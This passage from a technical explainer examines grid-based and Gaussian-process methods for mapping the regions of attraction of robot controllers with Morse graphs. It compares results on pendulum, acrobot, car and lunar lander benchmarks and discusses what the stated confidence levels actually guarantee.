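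On a real system the engineer doesn't know in advance which nodes are false. One test is to refine the grid. Kalies, Rivas and Wehbe analysed a rimless wheel, a simple model of walking in which a set of spokes rolls down a slope. The Morse graph had 20 nodes on a grid of 128 × 128 cells and 17 on a grid of 2,048 × 2,048. Both graphs contained the steady rolling cycle, an unstable rest point and a path from the rest point to the cycle, but the other nodes changed with the resolution.

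A second test is the Conley index, an algebraic label computed from the shape of a component and the way the dynamics carry it onto itself. If F is an outer approximation, a nontrivial index proves that the component contains real recurrent behaviour. A trivial index is inconclusive. In a population model studied by Bailon and colleagues, the component around the origin had a trivial index although the origin is a real, unstable rest point. Their software, CMGDB, can subdivide just the cells of a doubtful component, and if the component disappears, it contained no real recurrent behaviour.

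The index takes its name from Charles Conley, whose decomposition theorem underlies the approach. His theorem separates the recurrent part of a system's dynamics from the rest, where trajectories move "downhill" and never return. Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2014) studied how finite graphs can capture this structure in *Lattice Structures for Attractors II*. They proved that for any finite collection of attractors, sufficiently fine and tight outer approximations represent all of them and the relations between them. Their result doesn't specify how fine the grid must be.

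### How long to run and what to do at the edge

On a grid, the choice of τ can change the attractors found, although in theory any fixed τ above zero gives the same ones. A pendulum that turns at 1 radian per second moves 0.01 radians in a single propagation step, less than half the width of a cell. If τ were one step, almost every cell would map partly onto itself and its neighbours, and the whole range could become one component. If τ is one second, the same pendulum moves about 1 radian, or 40 cells.

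A long τ has drawbacks. Each run takes more steps, and the Lipschitz bound grows, which enlarges every ball and adds arrows. Numerical integration also becomes less accurate, so Kalies, Rivas and Wehbe keep τ as small as they can while still moving states clearly across the grid. Vieira and colleagues have no formula for the best value and choose τ so that all the runs fit within a time limit. A single value may also suit one part of the range better than another, since a pendulum moves more slowly near upright than when it is swinging.

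The theorem assumes that trajectories never leave the working range. When some do, Vieira and colleagues add an exit node to the graph and draw an arrow to it from every cell with a run that ends outside. No arrow leaves the exit node, so it acts as another attractor, and they remove the cells assigned to it from the other regions. The engineer will miss a trajectory that leaves the range and returns within τ if they check only the end of each run.

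When the graph had an exit node, Vieira and colleagues also changed the rule for assigning cells to consider only the lowest nodes a cell can reach, ignoring recurrent components on the way. The new rule recovers cells that false recurrence would otherwise exclude, but the theorem does not cover it, because a trajectory might stay in one of the ignored components.

### The cost of more dimensions

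The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of trials needed for a claim about every start. At the pendulum's 256 divisions per axis, a four-dimensional grid would have 4.3 billion cells. A quadrotor with 12 state variables would need a trillion cells even at 10 divisions per axis. Bailon and colleagues restrict their graph computations to three dimensions or fewer.

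Vieira and colleagues used 1,048,576 cells for each of their larger systems. Dividing an acrobot's four-dimensional state space evenly into that many cells gives only 32 divisions per axis, so each cell spans 11 degrees in both angles and 0.375 radians per second in both velocities.

Even the pendulum's grid is too large to test on hardware. Its 65,536 one-second runs would take 18 hours of motion, and someone would have to set the pendulum to an exact angle and velocity before each run. The later method of Vieira and colleagues instead gets the corner values from a Gaussian process fitted to far fewer trials.

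### Results for a pendulum, an acrobot and a car

The 2022 experiments covered three simulated systems, including an acrobot and a car. The acrobot is a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links, and the goal is to balance it upright. The car steers with its front wheels and cannot reverse, and its state is its position and heading. One of the car's controllers is a textbook design by Peter Corke that sets speed in proportion to the distance from the goal and steering in proportion to two angles. The learned controllers were trained with reinforcement learning.

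Vieira and colleagues estimated the true region for each controller by simulating a dense grid of starting states over a long fixed time. In most cases this grid was far denser than the method's own. For comparison, they ran the neural-network method of Richards and colleagues, which learns a Lyapunov function. In the table, the percentages found are shares of the true region, and the unidentified percentages are shares of the whole working range.

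| System and controller | True region, share of range | Found by grid method | Unidentified by grid method | Steps, grid method | Found by neural network | Steps, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 38.63% | 97.49% | 1.66% | 6.6 million | 97.54% | 667.1 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 18.56% | 98.5% | 1.25% | 6.6 million | 30.18% | 341.9 million |
| Acrobot, LQR | 100% | 96.36% | 3.64% | 1.1 billion | 89.06% | 5.7 billion |
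| Acrobot, hybrid | 100% | 98.75% | 1.25% | 2.1 billion | 13.79% | 533 million |
| Car, LQR | 8.6% | 0% | 100% | 520 million | 7.55% | 9.9 million |
| Car, Corke | 70.65% | 86.69% | 24.5% | 13 million | 10.23% | 37.5 million |
| Car, learned | 100% | 100% | 0% | 520 million | 91.47% | 704.6 million |

The grid method found at least 96% of the true region in five of the seven cases, and Vieira and colleagues report no false positives in any of them. For the pendulum under LQR, the neural network found as much of the goal's region as the grid method did, but left 61% of the range unidentified. The Morse graph also showed where most of the starting states that fail end up.

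According to the paper, the method needs one or two orders of magnitude less computation than the neural network. That holds for the pendulum, where the ratios are about 100 and 50, but the ratio is about five for the acrobot under LQR and 1.4 for the learned car controller. In two cases, the grid method needed more steps than the network.

The grid method saves less computation when compared with plain simulation. Simulating the pendulum from the same 65,536 corners for a full five seconds would take about 33 million steps, only five times as many as the grid method used. The main advantage of the short runs is that they support a statement about every state in a cell, provided L is right.

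The map also reflected a change in the dynamics. Vieira and colleagues raised the pendulum's torque cap from 0.637 to 0.724 and then 0.736 Nm, and the method found at least 97% of the goal's region at each setting. As the cap rose, one of the failure attractors met an unstable rest point and both disappeared. The same should happen in the pendulum of Gross and colleagues if its cap rises to the full gravity torque of 2.98 Nm. Its unstable rest point, at 30 degrees, and its attractor, at 150 degrees, would then meet at 90 degrees.

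On a coarse grid, the learned car controller appeared to have a ring-shaped attractor. When the car reaches the goal with the wrong heading, it drives a loop to correct its heading, and on large cells that loop looks like endless circling. On a finer grid, the attractor shrank to a set around the goal. The acrobot's map had a similar false node, caused by long trajectories.

The method failed on the car under LQR. After 520 million steps, the graph contained a single attractor that filled 74% of the range, and the method could not identify the outcome from any cell. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to overly large cells. Halving the cell width on all three axes would take eight times as many runs, or about 4.2 billion steps, and might still not be enough. The map still placed no bad start in the goal's region. The Lyapunov methods reported regions for this controller, but these included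 false positives because the goal is not an attractor under it.

### Combining controllers with the help of the maps

A map of where one controller fails can also show how to make up for those failures with another controller. The robot should switch from controller A to controller B only at states inside B's region of attraction. If A always brings the robot to such a state, the robot eventually reaches B's goal from every start in A's region.

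For the car, Vieira and colleagues began with a Corke controller aimed at the original goal. The map showed that this controller's region did not cover the whole working range. They picked a second goal inside that region, near the edge of the working range, and computed a new map for a Corke controller aimed at it. The new controller's region contained every state the first one had missed. The combined controller steers toward the second goal until the car enters the first controller's region, then switches to the original goal. A further Morse graph confirmed that the combination works from the entire working range.

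The acrobot's learned controller had the opposite weakness. It could bring the robot within 0.6 of the goal state from everywhere in the range, but not within 0.1 in the time allowed. In the map for LQR, all states within 0.6 of the goal lie inside LQR's region, so LQR can take over there. In simulation, the combination reached the goal from all 625,000 starts tested, and its trajectories were about half as long as those of LQR alone.

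The handover relies on the second map being free of false positives. If A always brings the robot to the same small set of states and the map wrongly marks those states as successes, the combined controller fails from every start that depends on the handover, even if the wrong cells are a tiny share of the range. An engineer who can run only a few extra trials would do well to run some of them from the handover states.

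## Cutting the number of trials with a Gaussian process

The grid method runs the simulator from every corner of every cell, although neighbouring corners usually lead to neighbouring states. Two pendulums released at rest from 20 and 21.4 degrees will be in similar states one second later, so the second run adds little information. In the later method of Vieira and colleagues, the engineer therefore runs short trials from a few hundred or a few thousand starts, fits a Gaussian process to them, and takes the corner values from the fitted model.

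### Predicting a trial that nobody has run

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. It can model one output of the time-τ map, such as the pendulum's angle after one second. Before any trial, the model treats the angle reached from each start as a normal random variable, and the angles reached from two nearby starts are strongly correlated. Because of this correlation, a trial from one start narrows the range of plausible angles from the other.

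The kernel k(x, x′) sets the correlation between the function's values at two states. It equals 1 when the states coincide and usually falls toward 0 as they move apart. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length-scale that sets how far a trial's influence reaches.

Suppose the engineer has run N trials and recorded one output from each, in a list y. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between all pairs of starts, and let k(x) be the list of kernel values between a new state x and the N starts. Given the data, the output at x has a normal distribution with mean and variance

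μ(x) = β + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − β)

s²(x) = σ² (1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)).

Here β and σ² are the mean and variance the model assumes before any data. Vieira and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If the sensors are noisy, an extra term on the diagonal of K accounts for the noise.

The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded results, and nearby trials generally have the most weight. Without noise, the variance is zero at each trial's start, grows between the starts and returns to σ² far from all of them. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Gramacy's 2020 textbook *Surrogates*, shows this with eight values of a sine wave, where the error band has zero width at each point and widens between them.

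The variance formula doesn't include the results y, so for fixed kernel parameters the engineer can calculate how much a trial would narrow the prediction before running it. The starting states also don't have to be independent, although they do for the trial counts behind a success rate. If 50 pairs of states come from one swing of the pendulum, K contains their correlations, and they reduce the variance near that swing but hardly anywhere else. The drawback is that erratic results in one region don't widen the error band only in that region. They can widen it only by changing the fitted kernel parameters, which affects the band everywhere.

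### Why learned controllers suit a Matérn kernel

The kernel also determines how smooth the model expects the dynamics to be. Under the squared exponential kernel, the function has derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, report Stein's argument that this is unrealistic for many physical processes. Stein recommended the Matérn family of kernels, which has an adjustable smoothness parameter ν. The general formula contains a Bessel function, but two cases are simple:

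k(r) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) for ν = 3/2

k(r) = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) for ν = 5/2.

The function has k derivatives only if ν is above k. At ν = 1/2 it is continuous but very rough. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential, and Rasmussen and Williams say that from about ν = 7/2 upward the two are hard to distinguish using a finite set of noisy data.

Vieira and colleagues use a Matérn kernel with ν above 1. They argue that a learned controller is typically Lipschitz continuous but not necessarily smooth, so a kernel that assumes less smoothness performs better. For example, a neural network made of piecewise linear units has kinks, and so does any controller where the motor reaches its torque cap. The kernel is still an imperfect match, because ν above 1 assumes a first derivative everywhere and a Lipschitz function may have none at a kink.

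The choice of kernel can matter a great deal when data are scarce. Take the function f(x) = 1.5·arctan(x) from the worked example of the grid method, and suppose that an engineer who doesn't know f has run trials only from 1 and 2. The results are 1.178 and 1.661. With β = 0, σ = 1 and ℓ = 1, the three kernels give these predictions at 1.5, where the true value is 1.474:

| Kernel | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
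|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| Squared exponential | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Every row uses the same data. The standard deviation falls by more than half only because the model assumes a smoother function, and in this example the predicted mean gets slightly worse.

Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on the prior. At −1, where the true value is −1.18, the ν = 3/2 kernel predicts 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost as large as before any trial.

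### What the model costs to compute

The standard way to solve the equations for K takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the number of trials makes the fit take eight times as long. For a system with M state variables, Vieira and colleagues give a training time on the order of M⁴N³ and a model memory on the order of (MN)².

With 1,200 trials, K has 1.44 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Fitting the model to all 65,536 starts on the pendulum's grid would give K 4.3 billion entries and take about 160,000 times as long. The method therefore suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money and a few thousand trials are enough.

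Making a prediction takes much less computation than fitting. After fitting, each mean takes about N multiplications and each variance about N². With N = 1,200 trials, predicting the means at every corner of the pendulum's grid takes about 80 million multiplications per output, and predicting the variances at every cell centre takes about 94 billion.

### From trials to a cell map

The engineer starts by collecting pairs of states a fixed time τ apart. Vieira and colleagues either run short trials of length τ from random starts or cut longer trajectories into pieces. For a simulated quadrotor that moves only up and down, they cut 100 trajectories, averaging 2.5 seconds, into 0.3-second pieces and obtained 800 pairs. Cutting up long runs is useful on hardware because someone has to reset the robot only once per run.

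They then fit one Gaussian process to each output. The pendulum has two outputs, the angle and the angular velocity after time τ. Each process takes the full starting state as input, but the model treats the errors in the two outputs as independent.

Next comes the map between cells. For each cell ξ, the engineer computes two boxes. R(ξ) is the smallest box that contains the predicted means for the cell's corners. E(ξ) is a confidence box around the predicted mean for the cell's centre, and its size depends on the standard deviations there. The cell gets an arrow to every cell that either box touches:

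F(ξ) = all cells that meet R(ξ) or E(ξ).

The confidence box has to contain all M outputs at once with probability 1 − δ. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so each output gets an interval with the higher confidence level (1 − δ)^(1/M). For two outputs at 95% confidence, that level is √0.95, or about 97.5%, which corresponds to ±2.24 standard deviations. The interval would be ±1.96 standard deviations for one output and ±2.49 for four.

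At 12.5%, each of the two intervals needs a level of only √0.125, or 35.4%, which is ±0.46 standard deviations. The 95% box is almost five times as wide on each axis and covers about 24 times the area. If the standard deviation of the pendulum's angle were 1 degree, the box would be 4.5 degrees wide at 95% and 0.9 degrees wide at 12.5%, compared with 1.4 degrees for a grid cell.

The engineer chooses the confidence level. Vieira and colleagues recommend the highest level that still gives an accurate picture of the dynamics. When the model is uncertain, 95% boxes touch so many cells that distinct attractors can merge, as they do in the grid method when the Lipschitz margin is too large. A lower level separates them again, but it also removes arrows that the true dynamics may follow. At 12.5%, the true end state from a cell's centre has, under the model, a seven in eight probability of lying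 outside the confidence box.

The two trials of f show the trade-off. Consider the cell [1, 2], which f maps into itself. The engineer ran trials at its corners, so the predictions there are exact and R runs from 1.18 to 1.66. With the ν = 3/2 kernel, the 95% interval at the centre runs from 0.70 to 2.31, which gives the cell a false arrow back to [0, 1] and another out of the range. The 12.5% interval runs only from 1.44 to 1.57, which removes both false arrows, but the map is then right only because the prediction at the centre happened to be good. One more trial, from 1.5, removes the uncertainty at the centre and makes the map right at 95% too.

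The engineer computes the Morse graph and the regions of attraction from the arrows, as in the grid method. This requires no Lipschitz constant, but R has no margin for states between the corners. Vieira and colleagues must therefore assume that there are enough data for F to be an outer approximation. Their confidence level also applies pointwise at the cell centres, whereas *A Homological Approach to Dynamics* (2026) maps a region that contains the whole graph of a one-dimensional function with a probability of at least 95%.

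As an optional last step, the engineer can add trials with the same τ, refit the model and recompute the graph. Trials spread over the whole range improve the graph overall, while trials inside the region of interest improve it there.

### 1,200 trials for the pendulum

The pendulum under LQR control shows why the last step matters. Vieira and colleagues first computed the map from 300 random trajectories, at 12.5% confidence. That map wrongly placed 2% of the working range in the region of attraction, an area about a twentieth the size of the true region.

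They then added ten trials at random points inside the estimated region and on its boundary, and repeated the procedure. After 90 rounds, they could compute the map at 95% confidence, and it had no false positives. To keep the confidence boxes as small as before at this higher confidence level, the extra trials would have had to cut the standard deviations by a factor of almost five.

The rule for placing new trials puts them inside the estimated region, so it is well suited to removing false positives, which all lie there. It is less suited to finding parts of the true region that the map has missed, unless they lie near the boundary. This may be one reason the method found only 91% of the true region, compared with 97% for the grid method. The missing 9% is about 3.5% of the working range.

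The 1,200 trials account for the paper's 120,000 propagation steps if each trial lasted 100 steps, or one second, as in the grid method. On a real pendulum, that would take 20 minutes of motion instead of 18 hours, not counting the time to set up each start. The same 20 minutes would allow 240 five-second trials from random starts. Those would give the success rate to within about six percentage points, but on their own they would give little information about the exact shape of the region.

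By the N³ rule, the 91 fits together take about 30 times as much computer time as a single fit to all 1,200 trials. An engineer could avoid most of this computation by adding trials in larger batches, but would then place them less precisely.

Knowing when to stop running trials would also be harder on hardware. Vieira and colleagues could count false positives because they had simulated the pendulum from a dense grid of starting states. An engineer with a real robot sees only the standard deviations and how the map changes from round to round. It is also not known how fast the estimated Morse graph approaches the true one as trials accumulate.

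### Results on seven benchmarks

The seven tests, all in simulation, covered the pendulum, the quadrotor, the lunar lander, the learned controller for the forward-only car, the two acrobot controllers, and mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning problem. The table gives the share of the true region that each method found and the number of propagation steps it used. It gives false positives only for the Gaussian process method, as a share of the whole working range.

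| System and controller | Found by grid method | Found by Gaussian process method | False positives | Steps, grid method | Steps, Gaussian process method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, learned | not tested | 100% | none reported | not tested | 25,000 | unknown |
| Pendulum, LQR | 97% | 91% | 2% at first, 0% after refinement | 6.6 million | 120,000 | 55 times |
| Mountain car, learned | 100% | 100% | none reported | 6.6 million | 3,000 | 2,200 times |
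| Lunar lander, time-optimal | 100% | 79% | 1% to 22% | 1 million | 300,000 | 3.3 times |
| Forward-only car, learned | 100% | 100% | none reported | 520 million | 10,000 | 52,000 times |
| Acrobot, LQR | 96% | 100% | none reported | 1.1 billion | 100,000 | 11,000 times |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 99% | 100% | none reported | 2.1 billion | 2.5 million | 840 times |

Vieira and colleagues summarise the saving over the grid method as two to four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 to 10,000. The individual savings run from a factor of about 3 to 52,000, and only mountain car and the hybrid acrobot fall strictly within the stated range. They also write that the Gaussian process method finds a larger share of the true region than the alternatives on every system except the lander, but on the pendulum both the grid method and the Lyapunov neural network found more.

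A later paper, *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023), misleadingly reports 97% accuracy for the pendulum with 120,000 steps, 6,000 times fewer than the neural network. The 97% comes from the grid method, which took 6.6 million steps, about 100 times fewer than the network. The Gaussian process method took 120,000 steps, about 5,600 times fewer than the network, but reached only 91%.

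In the quadrotor case study, the graph divided the range into states that approach the target height from above and states that approach from below, with a shared set around the goal where all trajectories settle. But all 100 training trajectories had reached the goal, so the model had no failures to learn from. In the mountain car case study, 300 one-second trials were enough to use 95% confidence, and the graph had the two nodes expected from the true dynamics.

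For the forward-only car, 1,000 one-second trials reproduced the ring-shaped attractor that the grid method had found at coarse resolution. With 40-second trials, long enough for the car to finish correcting its heading, the attractor shrank to 0.008% of the range. On the acrobot, more trials lowered the uncertainty but barely changed the size of the attractor.

### Where the large savings come from

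Some of the largest savings depend on the length of a propagation step. The step counts for the quadrotor and the hybrid acrobot are consistent with the 0.01-second steps of the 2022 experiments. For instance, 1,000 acrobot trials of 25 seconds make 2.5 million steps at that length.

The other counts look too low if each step lasts 0.01 seconds. For the forward-only car, 1,000 one-second trials would take 100,000 steps instead of 10,000. For the acrobot under LQR, 1,000 trials of 14 seconds would take 1.4 million instead of 100,000. Mountain car would need 30,000 instead of 3,000. Longer simulator steps could explain the difference. With 0.01-second steps, the savings would be about 5,200 times for the forward-only car, 790 for the acrobot under LQR and 220 for mountain car.

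On hardware, the number of trials often matters more than the number of steps, since each trial needs a reset. The pendulum needed 55 times fewer trials and steps than with the grid method. The forward-only car and both acrobot controllers each needed 1,000 trials instead of 1,048,576, about 1,050 times fewer. The car's total number of steps fell by a larger factor because its trials were also shorter, at 10 steps each instead of 500.

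The systems with large savings were also easy to map. In the dense simulations, the learned car controller and both acrobot controllers reached the goal from the entire working range, so no map could contain a false positive, and one that marked every state as a success would score 100%. When every trajectory ends near the goal, a long τ also makes the time-τ map almost constant, which a Gaussian process can learn from few trials. That probably helped on the acrobot, where the trials lasted 14 and 25 seconds.

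A separatrix makes the problem harder, because the time-τ map looks more like a step there as τ grows. For the pendulum and the lander, the map had to separate failing starts from successful ones, and the number of trials fell by factors of 55 and 3.3. An engineer looking for where a controller fails can expect a reduction closer to these than to a factor of 52,000.

### Why the method failed on the lunar lander

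The lander moves straight down toward the Moon, and its state is its height, vertical velocity and mass. The controller lets it fall freely, then applies full thrust until touchdown. The Gaussian process method found 79% of the true region and falsely included between 1% and 22% of the whole working range, and adding trials did not solve the problem.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the failure to the goal. A soft landing means zero height and zero velocity, but the final mass depends on how much fuel the lander has burned. The goal is therefore a line of states, one for each possible final mass, and this line is not an attractor. In their view, this breaks the assumption that the time-τ map is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a standard stationary kernel. Under a stationary kernel, the correlation between the map's values at two states depends only on the states' relative position,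 which amounts to assuming that the map is equally smooth everywhere.

The abrupt change in thrust at ignition may add to the difficulty. The lander accelerates downward just before ignition and brakes just after. A kernel that suits the long free fall is too smooth around ignition, while one rough enough for ignition makes the model needlessly uncertain elsewhere. In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's poor results on another abruptly switching system to the smoothness assumption.

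The grid method found the lander's whole region without false positives, using 1 million steps. For anyone with a simulator, running the extra 700,000 steps is better than accepting a map that may wrongly mark up to a fifth of the range as safe. Vieira and colleagues suggest trying less conventional kernels for such systems. The more immediate difficulty for an engineer is noticing the failure, because the lander's false positives showed up only in a comparison with a dense set of simulations.

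## What the stated confidence level covers

With the method of Vieira and colleagues, "95% confidence" on a Gaussian process map applies to one cell centre at a time. It does not mean a 95% chance that the whole map is right, and a region of attraction depends on many cells at once. A stronger guarantee exists, but it requires wider confidence sets and assumptions that a robot may not satisfy.

### One cell centre at a time

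Vieira and colleagues draw a confidence box around the end state predicted from the centre of each grid cell. At 95% confidence, each box has a 5% chance of missing the true end state, even if the model's assumptions hold. On a grid of 128 × 128 cells (16,384 in all), about 819 boxes would miss on average. At 12.5% confidence, the level used for the first pendulum map, about 14,336 would miss.

Whether the misses are related affects their pattern but not these averages. Neighbouring cells rely on the same few trials, so their errors tend to occur together. One map may have no misses, while another has a patch of them in an area with few trials.

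A miss doesn't always make the map wrong. Each cell also gets arrows to the cells around the predicted end states of its corners, and these may include the true destination. A missing arrow is also harmless if the omitted cell leads to the same attractor as the others. But one missing arrow across the separatrix can place a failing cell in the goal's region, along with other cells whose paths run through it. Longer paths give more chances for this to happen. If a pendulum takes five one-second steps to settle and the errors are independent, all five boxes contain the true end states of their steps only 77% of the time.

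Vieira and colleagues describe the result as a pointwise confidence level for the global dynamics. That wording is easy to misread, because the method does not give the probability that the Morse graph or a whole region of attraction is correct.

### A guarantee for all cells at once

Batko and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of the stronger kind in a paper released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a SIAM journal in 2024. They bound the probability that the map between cells misses no transition anywhere. Their set G contains the pair (x, y) whenever the arrows allow state x to reach state y. If G contains (x, φ(x)) for every state x, with a small margin, the arrows form an outer approximation and the theorem behind the grid method applies.

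The proof divides the accepted risk δ into δ₁ for the vertices, which are the corners of all the cells, and δ₂ for the states between them. The engineer draws a confidence ellipse E(v) around the predicted end state of each vertex v. The ellipses must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁, every ellipse contains the true end state of its vertex. The engineer also needs a constant L large enough that a random function drawn from the fitted process has a Lipschitz constant above L with probability at most δ₂.

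Suppose that neither condition fails. A state x in a cell with diagonal d is at most d away from any corner v of that cell, so φ(x) is within L × d of φ(v), which lies in E(v). Since this is true for every corner, φ(x) lies in the set

Q(ξ) = all states within L × d of E(v), for every corner v of the cell ξ.

The cell gets an arrow to every cell that Q(ξ) touches. If δ₁ + δ₂ = δ, the mapped set contains all of φ with probability at least 1 − δ.

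This step works for any number of trials, but with few trials the sets may be so large that the attractors merge. Batko and colleagues therefore also prove, in their main theorem, that enough random trials and small enough cells can make Q as small as desired at any confidence level below 100%. The theorem gives no formula for the number of trials needed.

The guarantee also requires every Q(ξ) to stay inside the working range. If any Q(ξ) extends beyond it, Batko and colleagues declare that the method has failed at that confidence level, and they suggest using a larger range, more data or a lower confidence level. Their theorem has no counterpart to the grid method's exit node, which collects trajectories that leave the range.

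### The cost on a 128 × 128 grid

A grid of 128 × 128 cells has 129 × 129 = 16,641 vertices. For two outputs, such as the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, an ellipse with a radius of r standard deviations misses the true end state with probability exp(−r²/2). A 95% ellipse at a single vertex therefore needs

r = √(−2 ln 0.05) = 2.45.

To cover all the vertices jointly, Batko and colleagues' simplest choice gives each one a level of 0.95^(1/16,641). This allows a miss about three times in a million, so

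r = √(−2 ln 0.0000031) = 5.04.

The radius roughly doubles and the area grows by a factor of 4.2. Keeping the ellipses the same size would take enough extra trials to roughly halve the standard deviations. This increase is modest for 16,641 simultaneous claims, and the radius grows slowly as the number of vertices rises. A grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells has over a million vertices and needs a radius of 5.80. These figures assign the whole 5% to the vertices. Assigning half of it to the Lipschitz constant raises the radius on the 128 × 128 grid to 5.18.

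The Lipschitz margin can enlarge the set more than the ellipses do. On this grid, the pendulum's cells are 2.8 degrees wide and 0.098 radians per second tall. If L were 2, the margin L × d would be 0.22, which is 12.6 degrees in angle, or 4.5 cells on each side. If the standard deviation of the predicted angle were 1 degree, the ellipse would extend only 5 degrees from the prediction. Intersecting the enlarged ellipses from all four corners makes the set somewhat smaller.

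A finer grid reduces the margin without new trials. With 1,024 divisions per axis, the margin falls to 1.6 degrees, but the computer has to predict variances at 64 times as many vertices. This is usually less work than running more trials on the robot.

### Four examples with at most ten data points

Batko and colleagues tested their method on one-dimensional functions, again with f in place of φ. They drew the data points at random and used the squared exponential kernel.

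| Function | Data points | Cells | Dynamics found at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3·arctan(8x − 4) + 0.5 | 8 | 512 | two attractors |
| 3.15x(1 − x) | 4 | 2,048 | a cycle of two states |
| 3.5x(1 − x) | 8 | 32,768 | a cycle of four states and one of two |
| 2·exp(−5(x − 1)²) | 10 | 1,024 | chaotic motion |

With 1,024 cells, the same four data points revealed only a rest point of the map 3.15x(1 − x). Doubling the number of cells revealed the cycle.

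These data sets are very small, but the functions are smooth and the researchers knew them. They didn't have the constants that determine how large L must be, so they set L to 8 in every example, which is at least twice the true Lipschitz constant. They could also check afterwards that G contained the function. An engineer with a black-box controller can't compare L with the true Lipschitz constant or check G in this way. The engineer could instead draw many random functions from the fitted process and choose an L that few of their Lipschitz constants exceed, but that L would be only as reliable as the fit.

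Mischaikow and Thieme (2022), in *Conditioned Weiner Processes as Nonlinearities*, criticise the preprint, which Mischaikow co-wrote, on a related point. They call its result asymptotic and say it cannot rigorously give the confidence for one fixed data set. The published proof covers a fixed data set once L is large enough, so the remaining difficulty is finding that L.

Mischaikow and Thieme avoid the problem by using Brownian motion, a very rough random process, to model the function between data points. They can then calculate the exact probability that the function stays within given limits on each interval. From 11 data points, they found two attractors with a probability of 99.89%. In another example, the probability for the dynamics over the whole range was only 12%, but it rose to 63% when they restricted the claim to the part of the range around a cycle. A robot engineer could also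 raise the probability by narrowing the claim, but the exact formula works only in one dimension.

### Whether the robot is a typical random function

All these probabilities depend on the assumption that the true dynamics are a random draw from the chosen process. Batko and colleagues say that without this assumption, the confidence level describes only the functions that the process generates.

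In *A Homological Approach to Dynamics*, Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst illustrate this with eight yearly counts of an animal population, which give seven pairs of consecutive counts. They conclude that the population settles into alternating between two levels. Their 95% confidence is the share of functions that behave this way, given the kernel and the data. They note that the choice of kernel influences which functions they consider.

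A robot has only one time-τ map, and the engineer can apply the 95% to that map only by assuming that it resembles a typical draw from the model. The lunar lander violated this assumption, and joint confidence sets would not have corrected the model.

### Kernel parameters estimated from the same data

The formulas for the mean and variance treat the length-scale ℓ as known, but the engineer usually estimates it from the same trials. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) warn that this can make the error band too narrow. The risk is greatest with few trials, because both short and long length-scales can then fit the results.

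The example f(x) = 1.5·arctan(x), with trials only from x = 1 and x = 2, shows the effect. With the ν = 3/2 Matérn kernel, β = 0 and σ = 1, maximum likelihood gives a length-scale ℓ of about 3. The data are only 1.7 times as probable under ℓ = 3 as under ℓ = 1, which is weak evidence for the longer length-scale. But the standard deviation at x = 1.5 is 0.41 with ℓ = 1 and 0.11 with ℓ = 3.

The difference is more serious far from the data. At −1, where the true value is −1.18, the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 2.1 with ℓ = 1. With the fitted ℓ, it runs from −0.89 to 1.81 and excludes the true value. Computing joint confidence over many vertices would widen the interval but would still treat a poorly known length-scale as exact.

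The confidence level depends just as much on the assumed variance. In one example, Mischaikow and Thieme assume a variance parameter of 1 and find an 86% probability that a random function keeps every trajectory inside the range. With the same data and the value of 1/16 that they use in their other examples, the probability would be nearly 100%.

Capone and colleagues start from a prior over the length-scales and use the data to find a range that contains the true ones with high probability. They then take the standard deviation under the shortest length-scales in that range and multiply it by a factor that covers all the others. That factor is at least

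γ = √(product over inputs of longest length-scale / shortest length-scale).

For the pendulum's two inputs, if each length-scale were uncertain by a factor of four, γ would be 4. With the squared exponential kernel, γ can be smaller. In experiments, this robust bound did better than a standard Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian one. The bound still depends on the kernel family being right, and the engineer has to choose the prior over length-scales.

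### Smoothness

The theorem of Batko and colleagues requires a smoother kernel than the later method of Vieira and colleagues. Batko and colleagues' bound on the Lipschitz constant of random functions requires a kernel with derivatives up to order four. The squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν above 2 qualify, so the theorem covers ν = 5/2 but not ν = 3/2. Vieira and colleagues require only ν above 1, to suit learned controllers.

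The smoother kernel, with ν = 5/2, would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it may fit the robot less well, and it narrows the error band without any new data, as in the arctangent example. An engineer who adopts it only to gain a joint guarantee may get a formally stronger but less believable confidence level. A similar theorem may be possible for ν = 3/2, since random functions with that value have finite Lipschitz constants on a bounded range.

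### Choosing the level after seeing the map

Vieira and colleagues' rule for choosing the confidence level requires looking at the map first. Under a frequentist reading, the guarantee applies only to a procedure fixed in advance, so adjusting the level until the map looks right invalidates it.

Under a Bayesian reading, trying several confidence levels does no harm by itself. Given the model and the data, each mapped set has its own probability of containing φ, and looking at other sets doesn't change that probability. Batko and colleagues openly rely on this. For the function 3.15x(1 − x), they did not find the cycle at the 97.5% level when they used equal confidence at every point. They found it at the same overall level after narrowing the intervals near the cycle and widening them elsewhere.

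A slightly wrong model is dangerous because, in searching for a set that separates the attractors, the engineer may pick one that is narrow exactly where the model is overconfident.

An engineer can guard against this by fixing the level beforehand and reporting the results at other levels. For the one-dimensional quadrotor, Vieira and colleagues obtained nine nodes whether they set the level at 12.5% or 95%.

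### Error bounds for a fixed function

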